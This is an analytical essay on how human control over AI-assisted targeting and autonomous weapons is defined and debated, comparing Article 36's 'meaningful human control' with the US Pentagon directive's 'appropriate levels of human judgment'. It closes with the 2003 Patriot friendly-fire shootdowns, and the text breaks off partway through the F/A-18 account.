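# Meaningful human involvement in AI-assisted targeting and autonomous weapons

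## How a target is chosen, approved and struck

Armed forces use artificial intelligence in targeting in two main ways. Some software searches sensor data and intelligence files for possible targets and presents them to people, who decide whether to attack. Some weapons find and strike targets themselves once a person has switched them on. Governments, arms companies and campaigners mostly agree that people must stay involved in both cases, but disagree about what form that involvement must take. Many states and campaign groups want "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems* (Directive 3000.09) uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

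Either phrase is hard to assess without knowing what people in a targeting process do. In an air campaign, finding a target and deciding to strike it usually involves several people. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes selection as a gradual narrowing. Staff repeatedly apply political, operational, intelligence and legal criteria to a large pool of people and objects until a few remain that a commander will approve.

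NATO calls its procedure for planned strikes deliberate targeting. Analysts check how accurate and recent the intelligence on a candidate target is, and reviewers decide whether it is a lawful military objective. Staff then nominate targets, which means they propose them for attack, and rank them for the commander. Days or weeks can pass between the legal review and the strike. Targets found too late to be included in the plan go through dynamic targeting, which involves much the same work in far less time, sometimes only minutes.

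### One strike, step by step

The US Air Force splits dynamic targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Airmen also call these steps the kill chain. The wording goes back to General Ronald Fogleman, who as Air Force chief of staff predicted in 1996 that it would become possible to target "anything that moves on the surface of the Earth", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). The 2021 edition of *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* sets out each step. A 2026 revision added requirements on reducing civilian harm, according to the *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026).

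Suppose rockets have been landing on a base and the commander wants the launchers destroyed. The launchers sit on ordinary truck chassis. A drone is watching a rural district when a truck with a long, covered load pulls out of a barn.

The **find** step starts before the truck appears, when commanders decide which kinds of target matter and where to point the sensors. Then either image-recognition software or an analyst watching the video has to detect the truck. The software can process far more video than any analyst. The Pentagon's Project Maven uses such software on drone video and satellite images. At the end of this step, the truck is only a possible target.

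**Fix.** Staff turn more sensors on the truck to establish what it is and exactly where it is. An officer may have to reassign a second drone from another task. Software can merge the video, radar and signals data, compute coordinates, and compare the truck's shape or heat with a stored profile of a launcher. A person still decides how close the match has to be, but may have set that threshold months earlier. The military calls passing this test positive identification. Merel Ekelhof, a targeting scholar whom Sari cites, points out that a single intelligence source can sometimes satisfy the procedure without showing that the object is a lawful target.

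**Track.** The truck drives off and operators follow it. Software can hold a moving object from frame to frame, but tracking is harder when one truck goes under some trees and a truck comes out the other side. If the track breaks, the crew has to fix the target again, or even find it again, and someone must decide whether this is the same vehicle.

**Target.** This step involves most of the deliberation and can be the longest of the six. Staff check the truck against the no-strike list, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may fire). They pick a weapon, estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby, and seek approval to attack from whoever holds the authority to engage. Software can map the surroundings, estimate damage and rank the available aircraft and munitions. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*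 (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a US startup that has advertised a chatbot to help choose a munition for a given target.

**Engage.** An officer confirms that the truck is hostile and orders the attack, and the crew releases the weapon. Engagement refers only to this use of force. The software in an ordinary guided bomb steers it to the point the crew chose. An autonomous weapon can also do the searching and matching that people did in the earlier steps.

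**Assess.** After the strike, sensors observe the target area again, analysts judge whether the attack worked, and a commander decides whether to repeat it. Software can compare images from before and after.

The steps often overlap. When the armed drone that spots the truck can also hit it, finding and fixing happen almost at once, and approval may not need lengthy coordination. The Air Force encourages its staff to work on several steps in parallel to save minutes, so the pressure to shorten human deliberation predates the current AI tools. Sari finds such tools in use at every stage of the cycle, but no system that automates the whole cycle. Checking the quality of intelligence is one of the harder parts to automate, because a source's credibility can seldom be expressed as a number.

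### Systems that recommend and systems that strike

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or strike options for people, who decide whether to attack. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that the weapon's sensors measure heat, shape, movement or radio signals, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile". The person who activated the weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where.

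A decision-support system would show the covered truck on a screen with a label, and perhaps a score and a suggested weapon, and an officer would decide what to do next. If the officer used an autonomous weapon instead, they would send a munition into the district with a profile of the launcher, and the munition would search for a match and dive on it. Israel's Harpy already works like this against air-defence radars. It circles an assigned area, compares the radar emissions it picks up with a library of hostile signatures, and attacks a match. Sari stresses that this is a favourable case, because the emission the Harpy detects is the very feature that makes the radar a target. A truck's outline is much weaker evidence that the truck is a rocket launcher.

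Neither kind of system has to contain AI. The ICRC counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons, but Sari excludes them because a mine reacts to whatever touches it and doesn't choose between targets. States at the UN are still negotiating their own definition.

Blanchard and Bruun find that both kinds of system push some targeting decisions back to the design stage, where engineers and officers settle what a target looks like in general. AI in either can fail in surroundings it was not built for. The differences matter more for the question of human involvement:

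| | Decision-support system | Autonomous weapon system |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the targeting process | Potentially all of it, from planning to assessment | The execution of the strike |
| Relation to the human decision | Informs a decision that a person has yet to make | Carries out a general decision that a person made earlier |
| How a false identification does harm | A person believes it and acts on it | The weapon strikes unless something stops it |
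| When people judge lawfulness | With the system's output in front of them | Before they activate the weapon |
| Main legal worry | People lean on the output too heavily | Users cannot foresee or control the effects |
| Legal review as a new weapon | Unsettled | Required |

The same equipment can be either a targeting aid or an autonomous weapon. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire at the target the system has picked out, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the settings, orders and connections around a system can determine which kind it is. That seems right, and it makes a list of approved and forbidden products a poor way to regulate either kind.

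### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public debate uses a shorthand for these arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after the system is activated. Official American terms divide weapons slightly differently, into semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* objects that people routinely confuse such labels.

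Even a correct label gives only the person's place in the sequence. Two officers can both be in the loop for the strike on the truck but work under very different conditions. One has half an hour, the raw drone video, a lawyer in the room and the freedom to refuse. The other has a few seconds, sees a coloured box with a score beside it, and is under orders to clear the queue. A supervisor on the loop with ten minutes and a working abort switch may well prevent more bad strikes than the second officer, even though the strike nominally requires that officer's approval.

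Blanchard and Bruun describe how the second officer's situation arises. Faster recommendations lead to more attacks in quick succession, with less time for better information to arrive, and people tend to trust a machine's output over their own checking, a tendency known as automation bias. At worst, they write, militaries end up using decision support as a "de facto" autonomous weapon, with an operator who passively approves what the system proposes. Some states in the UN talks have raised a related worry that, if "selecting" a target means only giving final approval, a weapon would no longer be defined as autonomous once one person was added to rubber-stamp the machine's proposals.

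### The rules of attack and who must apply them

The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* confirm that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs every means and method of warfare, including AI. Its main text on attacks is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, but the duty to verify targets is also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified it.

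Under the rule of distinction, attackers may direct force only at combatants, at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A rocket launcher qualifies by its nature, while a farm truck hauling rockets qualifies by its use and may stop qualifying once the rockets are unloaded.

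Under the rule of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the expected incidental harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

Precautions in attack put the rules of distinction and proportionality into practice. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and cancel the strike if it turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking military needs into account. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, attackers must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

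These duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When states negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria thought this could realistically mean only senior commanders. Sari reports that a wider reading has since prevailed. The British military manual, for example, extends responsibility from commanders-in-chief down to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative. The test is whether the person has any discretion over how the attack is carried out. An officer who approves a machine's suggestion formally has that discretion, but whether they can use it depends on their time, information and authority, which labels such as "in the loop" don't describe.

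Attackers also have to decide how certain they must be that a target is lawful, and states have never agreed on a standard. Britain gives the target the benefit of any "substantial doubt". Norway requires the target to be more likely than not lawful, and France and Spain expect "reasonable certainty". Anyone who sets a confidence threshold in targeting software is taking a position on this question, even if they don't realize it.

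People can decide well in advance that rocket launchers are military objectives, but they can decide whether a particular truck is a launcher only after it has been found, and they have to keep checking. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, even a target on an approved list must still be verified. Proportionality depends most heavily on the circumstances at the moment of attack. If a school bus pulls up behind the truck, a proportionate strike can become disproportionate. There is no formula for weighing the passengers against the launcher, and few lawyers think current AI can do that weighing.

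Autonomous weapons are hard to fit into this scheme because the person makes the last decision before there is a specific target. In the ICRC's view, judgements about lawfulness "cannot be delegated to machine processes", so before activating a weapon, users must be satisfied that every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. Sari replies that nobody can verify a target that the weapon has not yet found. Taken strictly, the ICRC's premise would outlaw all autonomous weapons, which the ICRC does not claim. Sari would let a machine verify targets where it does so well enough and where the military disadvantage of waiting for a person would far outweigh the added protection.

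Sari's reading of the text is stronger, because the duty applies to the particular object attacked. The two positions differ less in practice than they seem to, at least near civilians. The ICRC would confine these weapons to places without civilians, and Sari suggests, as one option, programming them to break off an attack whenever civilians might be at risk. Under either approach, a munition searching for launchers among farm trucks would rarely fire.

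With decision support, a person decides on every attack with a specific target in view. This makes the legal position look simpler, but it can still be unclear who selected the target. Suppose that on the day of the strike the software sorted through 4,000 vehicles and showed the officer twelve, and the officer approved attacks on three and rejected the other nine. The software had already set aside 3,988 vehicles, and the officer knew the twelve mainly through the images and scores that came with them. If selecting means making the final choice, which is how the Protocol uses the word, the officer selected the targets. If it means the whole narrowing, which is how military staffs work and how Sari would define it for autonomous weapons, the software had done most of the selecting before the officer looked at the screen.

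## The two rival standards for human involvement

An officer who approves strikes on three of the twelve trucks on a screen has made a decision, but whether the officer controls the strikes is less clear and depends on the standard used. "Meaningful human control" started as a campaign group's demand for a new rule of international law. The American military's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", and senior Pentagon officials decide which levels are appropriate.

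### Article 36's proposal

In March 2013 a British defence minister told Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, argued in *Killer Robots* (2013) that this promise meant little until the government explained it. The group had found a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note that was hard to reconcile with the minister's words. The note said it was "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports possible targets to one that fires on them by itself, and that this would be legal as long as the drone's software could apply the law of war.

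Article 36 objected that the officials had treated proportionality as a problem that a good enough computer could solve. The group argued that the law leaves this moral judgement to individual people, who could have decided differently, and that handing it to machines would change the nature of the law, however well the machines performed.

The minister's promise was also too easy to keep. Somebody always sets some of the parameters of an autonomous weapon's mission, so a government could describe any such weapon as being under human control. Article 36 therefore called for meaningful human control "over individual attacks" and listed three minimum requirements:

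- **Information.** The operator and the planners need to know about the target area, the aim of the mission, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects there, and why anyone or anything has suggested a particular object as a target.
- **Action.** A person has to start the attack with a positive act.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to answer for the outcome.

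Article 36 accepted that "attack" is a legal term and that a single attack can hit several objects. It also acknowledged that navies already used automatic guns against incoming missiles, and that supporters of these guns pointed to the operators' knowledge of the sensors and their control over where and for how long the guns were active. But it objected that British doctrine gave no guidance on setting such limits. It argued that control would stop being meaningful once a weapon carried out a series of attacks that each needed a new assessment of the target, the surroundings and the likely harm.

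The choice of adjective caused a long argument. Article 36 (2016) explained "meaningful" with two premises that it expected most people to accept. The first is that a machine applying force with no human control is unacceptable. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue, without understanding the situation, does not really control anything. The group used "meaningful" to describe the kind of control this person lacks. It conceded that the word was vague, but thought "sufficient" or "appropriate" would be equally vague until states spelled out what they wanted. It particularly disliked "appropriate" because that word ties the standard to the context.

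The vagueness also had a tactical purpose. Richard Moyes, who runs the group and coined the phrase, privately called it a "political concept" for getting states to negotiate a ban, according to his former collaborator Heather Roff in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*. Some governments distrusted the phrase for that reason, and the UN talks have since moved to "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

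### Four components of control

In a briefing paper for the April 2016 UN talks, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes tried to specify what meaningful human control consists of. They began with control over technology in general and named four things that increase it.

The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, meaning that users know how it will respond, its failures are not catastrophic, and users can find out why it did what it did. Users need accurate information about the result they want, the technology and the place where it will operate. A person has to act while that information still holds, and someone or something has to be able to intervene afterwards. Identifiable people have to be accountable, including people in the organisations that built and supplied the system.

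Predictability depends on the surroundings as well as the machine. A munition that searches for rocket launchers may be predictable over an empty desert but much less so among farms. Article 36 drew the general rule that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger search area or a longer search means less control. People and vehicles come and go, and the commander's aims may change after the launch. However, a large area of sea can be easier to understand than a small area of land.

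Roff and Moyes wanted human control over design, purchasing and training before a war; over each attack during it; and in holding people to account afterwards. They insisted that control during the war be exercised at the tactical level, the lowest at which someone has to make a legal judgement. A general's order to destroy the enemy's rocket forces would not be enough. They also ruled out letting a weapon go from one attack to the next without a person's order and a separate legal judgement.

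They worried that the meaning of "attack" would broaden. Most lawyers would call it one attack if a weapon struck several fighting vehicles in a small area that the commander knew well. If the same vehicles were scattered over a larger region, the commander would know less about what was near each of them, but no rule fixes the point at which one attack becomes many. A state could treat a week-long hunt across a province as one attack, and a single legal judgement at the start would then cover every strike. This is a good argument because it applies even to a weapon that never misidentifies a vehicle, since commanders could still authorise more strikes while knowing less about each one.

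The four components help a reviewer decide what to examine, but they are less useful for deciding whether a given weapon passes, because Roff and Moyes left political negotiation to settle how much predictability, information or time is enough. They also allowed that "timely" might mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that another machine might do the intervening. An automatic cut-out could therefore meet a requirement that most readers would take to be about people.

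### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), by two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, approaches the problem through theories of moral responsibility. It starts from "guidance control", which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed to explain when people are responsible for what they do. On that theory, the process that leads to an action has to respond to reasons, and it has to be the person's own. Someone whose phobia keeps them indoors while a neighbour needs help outside doesn't meet the first condition. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons but doesn't meet the second, because the reasons are somebody else's.

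Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated a weapon, its operators and the screens between them as one decision-making process and adapted both tests to it.

**Tracking** means that the system dependably responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. They explained this dependability with an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, that the system would have responded differently if the facts had been different. A system tracks the presence of children at a target if it would register them whenever they were there, and only then. A run of correct results does not prove that a system is tracking. In one well-known experiment, software learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by reacting to the snow behind the wolves, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

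**Tracing** means that the system's conduct leads back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for the system's conduct. They need not be in control at the last moment. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to avoid a crash but is still responsible for it because they chose to drink and drive.

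Both conditions can be applied to the munition that searches for rocket launchers. Suppose that nearly all the launchers in its training photographs stood next to an earth bank, and the software learned to react to the bank. A major sends the munition out over a farming district, and it dives on a hay truck parked beside a dyke. Tracking failed because the major attacked to stop the rockets, but the munition's choice of target did not depend on whether the truck carried any. Tracing may have failed too, because neither the major nor an engineer at the manufacturer had both an understanding of the software and a sense of responsibility for its use. The engineer knew about the earth banks but assumed that the army would take responsibility for where it used the weapon. The major accepted that responsibility but believed that the software could recognize a farm truck.

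Better training photographs might correct the tracking failure, and a proper briefing for the major would correct the tracing failure. The munition would still not detect a school bus pulling up behind a real launcher. The major might solve this by closing the road first. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can gain control by simplifying a system's surroundings. Their example is a separate lane for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists.

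Campaigners may not like some implications of this account. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over it, because the weapon is doing what the commander wants and someone is clearly to blame. On this view, control is necessary for acceptable conduct but does not guarantee it. The account also does not require anyone to be watching at the moment of the strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought the robots of 2018 would fail the tracking condition if they started attacks unsupervised in unpredictable surroundings, but left open that later weapons might meet both conditions in suitable operations.

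Engineering alone also cannot establish tracking, because someone first has to decide which reasons are relevant and whose they are. Two governments could test the same munition and disagree about whether it tracks the relevant reasons if one would accept ten civilian deaths to destroy a launcher and the other would accept only one.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The American standard predates the campaigners' phrase by a few months. The Pentagon issued the first version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), that November, and a change in 2017 only updated titles and references. The first major revision came in January 2023, according to Scharre (2023), who had led the working group that drafted the original. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, mainly by adding AI ethics principles and a flowchart for officials, but it still does not forbid any type of autonomous weapon, as experts told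 Breaking Defense for *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023).

The 2023 text appears to be still in force. In May 2026, the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (Mako and Al-Thani, 2026) gave 2023 as the date of its last update, and commentators were still debating its definitions in July. The organisation around it is changing quickly. Vincent reported that in November 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a corrected memo meant to speed up the buying and fielding of counter-drone weapons (*Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, 2026), and that in December another memo set deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Both memos could affect how officials apply the directive, even if its wording stays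 the same.

The Department of Defense directive's central rule requires armed forces to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines "failure", "operator" and "target selection", but not "appropriate".

Other requirements are more definite. Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy trying to fool it. The weapon must finish an engagement within a time and area that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must break off or ask for further input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the state of the system, and switch its functions on and off. Anyone who authorizes or operates the weapon must take appropriate care and obey the law of war.

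None of this requires a person to approve each engagement. Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous only if an operator has selected the individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. A general class, such as one model of tank, is too broad. A homing missile that an officer fires at one particular truck is therefore semi-autonomous, while a munition sent out to find any truck that looks like a launcher is autonomous.

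That distinction largely determines who must approve the weapon. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapons need approval again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows for appropriate human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects other than the target, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Before fielding, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the place of use requires a new review.

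| System | Does the directive apply? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a truck an officer has selected | Yes, as a semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Supervised automatic gun that defends a crewed ship against a salvo of missiles | Yes | No |
| Supervised automatic weapon that defends a deployed drone or robot boat against equipment | Yes | No |
| Autonomous jammer that disables equipment without lethal or physical force | Yes | No |
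| Munition that searches a district for anything matching a launcher | Yes | Yes |
| The same munition after a substantial change to its intended targets | Yes | Yes, again |
| Autonomous cyber capability, or a mine | No | No |
| Headquarters software that ranks trucks for attack | Largely not, as it is not a weapon system | No |

The defensive exemptions are fairly narrow. They cover only systems that an operator supervises and can stop, and only "materiel" targets, so an automatic gun that selects people as targets would need senior review. For ships and bases, they also apply only to local defence against attacks that are too fast or too numerous. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not the basic rule about human judgment.

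The directive governs weapons, so it largely excludes decision-support software. If a missile or an armed drone has built-in software that finds, cues or prioritizes targets for an operator, the design and testing rules apply to that software as part of a semi-autonomous weapon. A headquarters program that does the same work and sends a list to a pilot is probably not a weapon system, so those rules would not apply to it. Its users must still obey the law of war, and the Pentagon's AI principles still require "appropriate levels of judgment and care". But the directive does not specify what the officer with twelve trucks on the screen must be able to see, or for how long. Article 36's proposal covers that officer at least partly, because its first requirement includes knowing why each object came up as a target.

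### Does control require someone at the moment of attack?

Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (*Ethics and Information Technology*) that some readings of meaningful human control cannot serve as a condition for permissible use. Wood calls these readings a "ban in disguise". If a person has to take part in every attack, no weapon that operates with a human out of the loop can qualify. A condition that no such weapon can meet does not help designers and commanders tell acceptable uses from unacceptable ones.

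Wood adds that the strict reading would prohibit weapons that hardly anyone objects to. Ships' anti-missile guns and the active protection systems on tanks often have to fire before a person could approve the shot. A weapon that splits into several warheads over an area could also be prohibited if each warhead counted as a separate attack, because nobody can foresee the exact conditions when it splits.

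Wood then attacks the tracking condition with the example of an office thermostat that adjusts the temperature to suit what Wood is wearing. When Wood wears a thick sweater, it cools the office, even if a colleague coming to a meeting has a medical condition and may fall ill in the cold. The thermostat does not respond to that moral reason, but Wood considers it still under control and blames the person who forgot about the colleague. Wood argues that weapons, likewise, have never had to understand reasons. They carry out processes, and people are responsible for setting them up properly.

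People can therefore control the weapon in advance by limiting what it can do. A munition with a range of five miles will not hit a city fifty miles away. Commanders can also limit where a weapon operates and how long it stays in the air, and choose which sensor readings count as a target. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car, but may mistake a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle for a tank. A responsible commander keeps it away from farms and construction sites, or uses it at night when the farmers are at home. Wood assumes that the people involved act in good faith and that the weapon does not keep learning after launch.

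The argument about limits set in advance is convincing, and much of it agrees with what the other side had already written. Article 36 had made the same point about area and duration in 2016, and in 2013 it had asked for a positive act to start an attack, which may include several targets. Roff denies that meaningful human control ever meant physical control over a weapon, since nobody physically controls an arrow or a bomb after releasing it. The "ban in disguise" charge better fits the stricter position of the campaign organisation Human Rights Watch, though it called for a ban openly. Wood quotes it as writing in 2016 that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons could guarantee meaningful human control.

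The thermostat example is less convincing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask whether the whole system of people and machines responds to the relevant reasons, not whether the machine itself understands morality. An office with a thermostat usually does respond, because a cold colleague can complain and someone can turn the heating up. Nobody can step in like this once a munition is out of contact. Wood also writes that a person who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun but is using it negligently. If so, we learn very little about whether a use is acceptable from knowing that someone has control. Wood avoids a standard that is almost impossible to meet, but accepts one so weak that almost any working weapon can meet it. We then have to rely on the law on negligence to separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones.

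### Whether people can still exercise control

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, raises a different objection. Her paper *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Artificial Intelligence, and the Problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2021) argues that the technology erodes the human agency that control depends on. People working within an AI-based targeting system see the world largely through its sensors and categories, at a speed set by the machine. They gradually lose the opportunity, and then the ability, to act as moral agents who could refuse. On this account, putting a person into such a system would not be enough to ensure control.

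The work of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who are more hopeful about control, offers some support for this. They cite research suggesting that people who rely on computers for their decisions feel less responsible for the consequences. They also repeat a list by Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. It includes the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, how much supervision it will need, whether staff could shut it down at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. A general may not have time to consider all this, even if a rule requires it.

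Wood's approach partly answers the problem Schwarz describes, because a planner who spends three days choosing a search area has time to compare sources, ask an engineer about the weapon's weaknesses or reject the plan. But the planner's map of where the farmers and launchers are may come from software, in which case the same problem arises earlier, during planning.

The extent of the erosion is partly an empirical question, and it surely varies with the workload, the design of the screen and the consequences of refusing. Schwarz's argument is therefore more convincing as a warning about certain jobs than as a proof that control is impossible. It is also as much of a problem for the Pentagon's standard as for Article 36's, since "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires people who can still judge.

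### Flexibility and the missing floor

American diplomats have resisted the term "human control" for years. Mako and Al-Thani report that at the UN talks in March 2026, over 70 states supported a binding standard of human control, while the US delegation rejected the term and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

The best American argument is that no single threshold suits every weapon. A system defending a base against a swarm of drones has seconds to react, and its targets are machines. A loitering munition over a city may have half an hour, and there are civilians below. A single rule for both could be too strict to let the base defend itself or too loose to protect the civilians. The right amount of human input may even differ between functions of the same weapon, such as navigation and firing.

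That is a good reason not to require a person's approval for every shot, but a weaker reason to have no minimum level of human involvement, because the minimum can vary with the situation. A rule could, for example, exempt defence against incoming missiles and require a human decision on each target near civilians. The Department of Defense directive already varies its paperwork requirements in this way, with different treatment for defensive systems, jammers and hunting munitions, but it does not do the same for what the person must know or be able to do.

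US delegates also say a new standard is unnecessary because existing law already requires human judgement about distinction, proportionality and precautions. Article 36's point about the stretching of "attack" applies here, because the law requires a judgement about each attack and a state that stretches the term needs fewer judgements. The Pentagon showed a similar preference for existing law in 2026 when it insisted on "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts.

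The Americans also argue that strict rules would handicap forces whose enemies observe none. This may well be true of some rules, but a military disadvantage doesn't settle how much human judgement an attack needs. They also point out that commanders remain accountable whatever the weapon does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition shows a gap in this argument. A court can name the commander as responsible, but if the commander could not realistically have known how the weapon would behave, punishment may be unfair and a criminal conviction hard to obtain.

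The obvious objection to the flexible standard is that "appropriate" sets no minimum. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. The objection is not quite fair to the engineering rules, which do set some minimum conditions and would exclude an untested weapon with incomprehensible controls. But it is correct about the human role, because the directive sets no minimum decision time or information and does not guarantee that an operator can refuse. Mako and Al-Thani, who are fairly sympathetic to the American position, warn that without stronger safeguards the standard may become "more formal than substantive".

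Much then depends on the senior reviewers. Human Rights Watch points out that in 2019, seven years after the first version, the Congressional Research Service found that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. In January 2023, an official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons. Reviewers may have done careful work since 2019, but outsiders have little way of learning what they consider appropriate.

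In a paper for the UN talks of December 2016, Roff argued that the two camps exaggerate their differences and that "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" amount to essentially the same thing. Both the campaigners and the Pentagon's law-of-war manual place legal duties on people, never on weapons. American doctrine also already has rules to ensure that forces carry out authorized orders and to prevent unauthorized use. Roff is probably right about cases where a commander sends one munition to search one valley for an hour, since both standards would lead to much the same questions.

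The two standards give different results for larger operations. Suppose an army wants to release fifty munitions to hunt launchers across a province for a week. Article 36 would treat this as a long series of attacks and require somebody to make a legal judgement about each one. The directive has no rule that excludes the plan in advance, though lawyers might object and the senior officials might refuse. The officials would check that the munitions keep to a time and an area consistent with the commander's intentions, and the plan would pass that check if the commander intends to hunt across the whole province for a week.

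## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and experiments on trust in machines

Both standards depend on people who can notice that a machine is wrong and act in time. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army relied on the crews of its Patriot air-defence batteries to do this. Within eleven days, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The investigations produced an unusually full public record of how people supervise an automated weapon.

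A Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air. Its software uses each object's flight path and other features to classify it as an aircraft or one of several kinds of missile, and displays it as a symbol on the operators' screen. The operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. In both modes, the operator can abort a missile in flight. The battery also sends a coded radio challenge, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically.

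### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF challenge and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly.

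The Tornado fitted the missile profile because the profile was very broad, covering the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide when only Iraq's posed a threat. The aircraft did not answer the battery's challenge because its transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted type of challenge that all coalition aircraft used. The British board of inquiry thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a transponder without power might not have answered that challenge either.

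The crew had little other information because their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States. They reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a nearby battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning the unit was working largely on its own.

The crew's best option was to wait. The board concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting meant staying in the path of what looked like a missile, and the Army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The person who decided to fire was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training, according to a book by Paul Scharre quoted in *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021).

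According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and its officials attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but counted the rules among eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot and how the Army operated it. The British list is more useful for judging human control because it explains why a crew that followed the rules still killed two allies.

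### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of what followed. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s and later led the Army's effort to make Patriot operators more vigilant.

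On 2 April, electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the battalion's command post wanted the batteries to prepare and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor, a PAC-3, used its own seeker to find the target at the end of its flight, and the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who had been on a bombing run near Karbala, according to CBS News.

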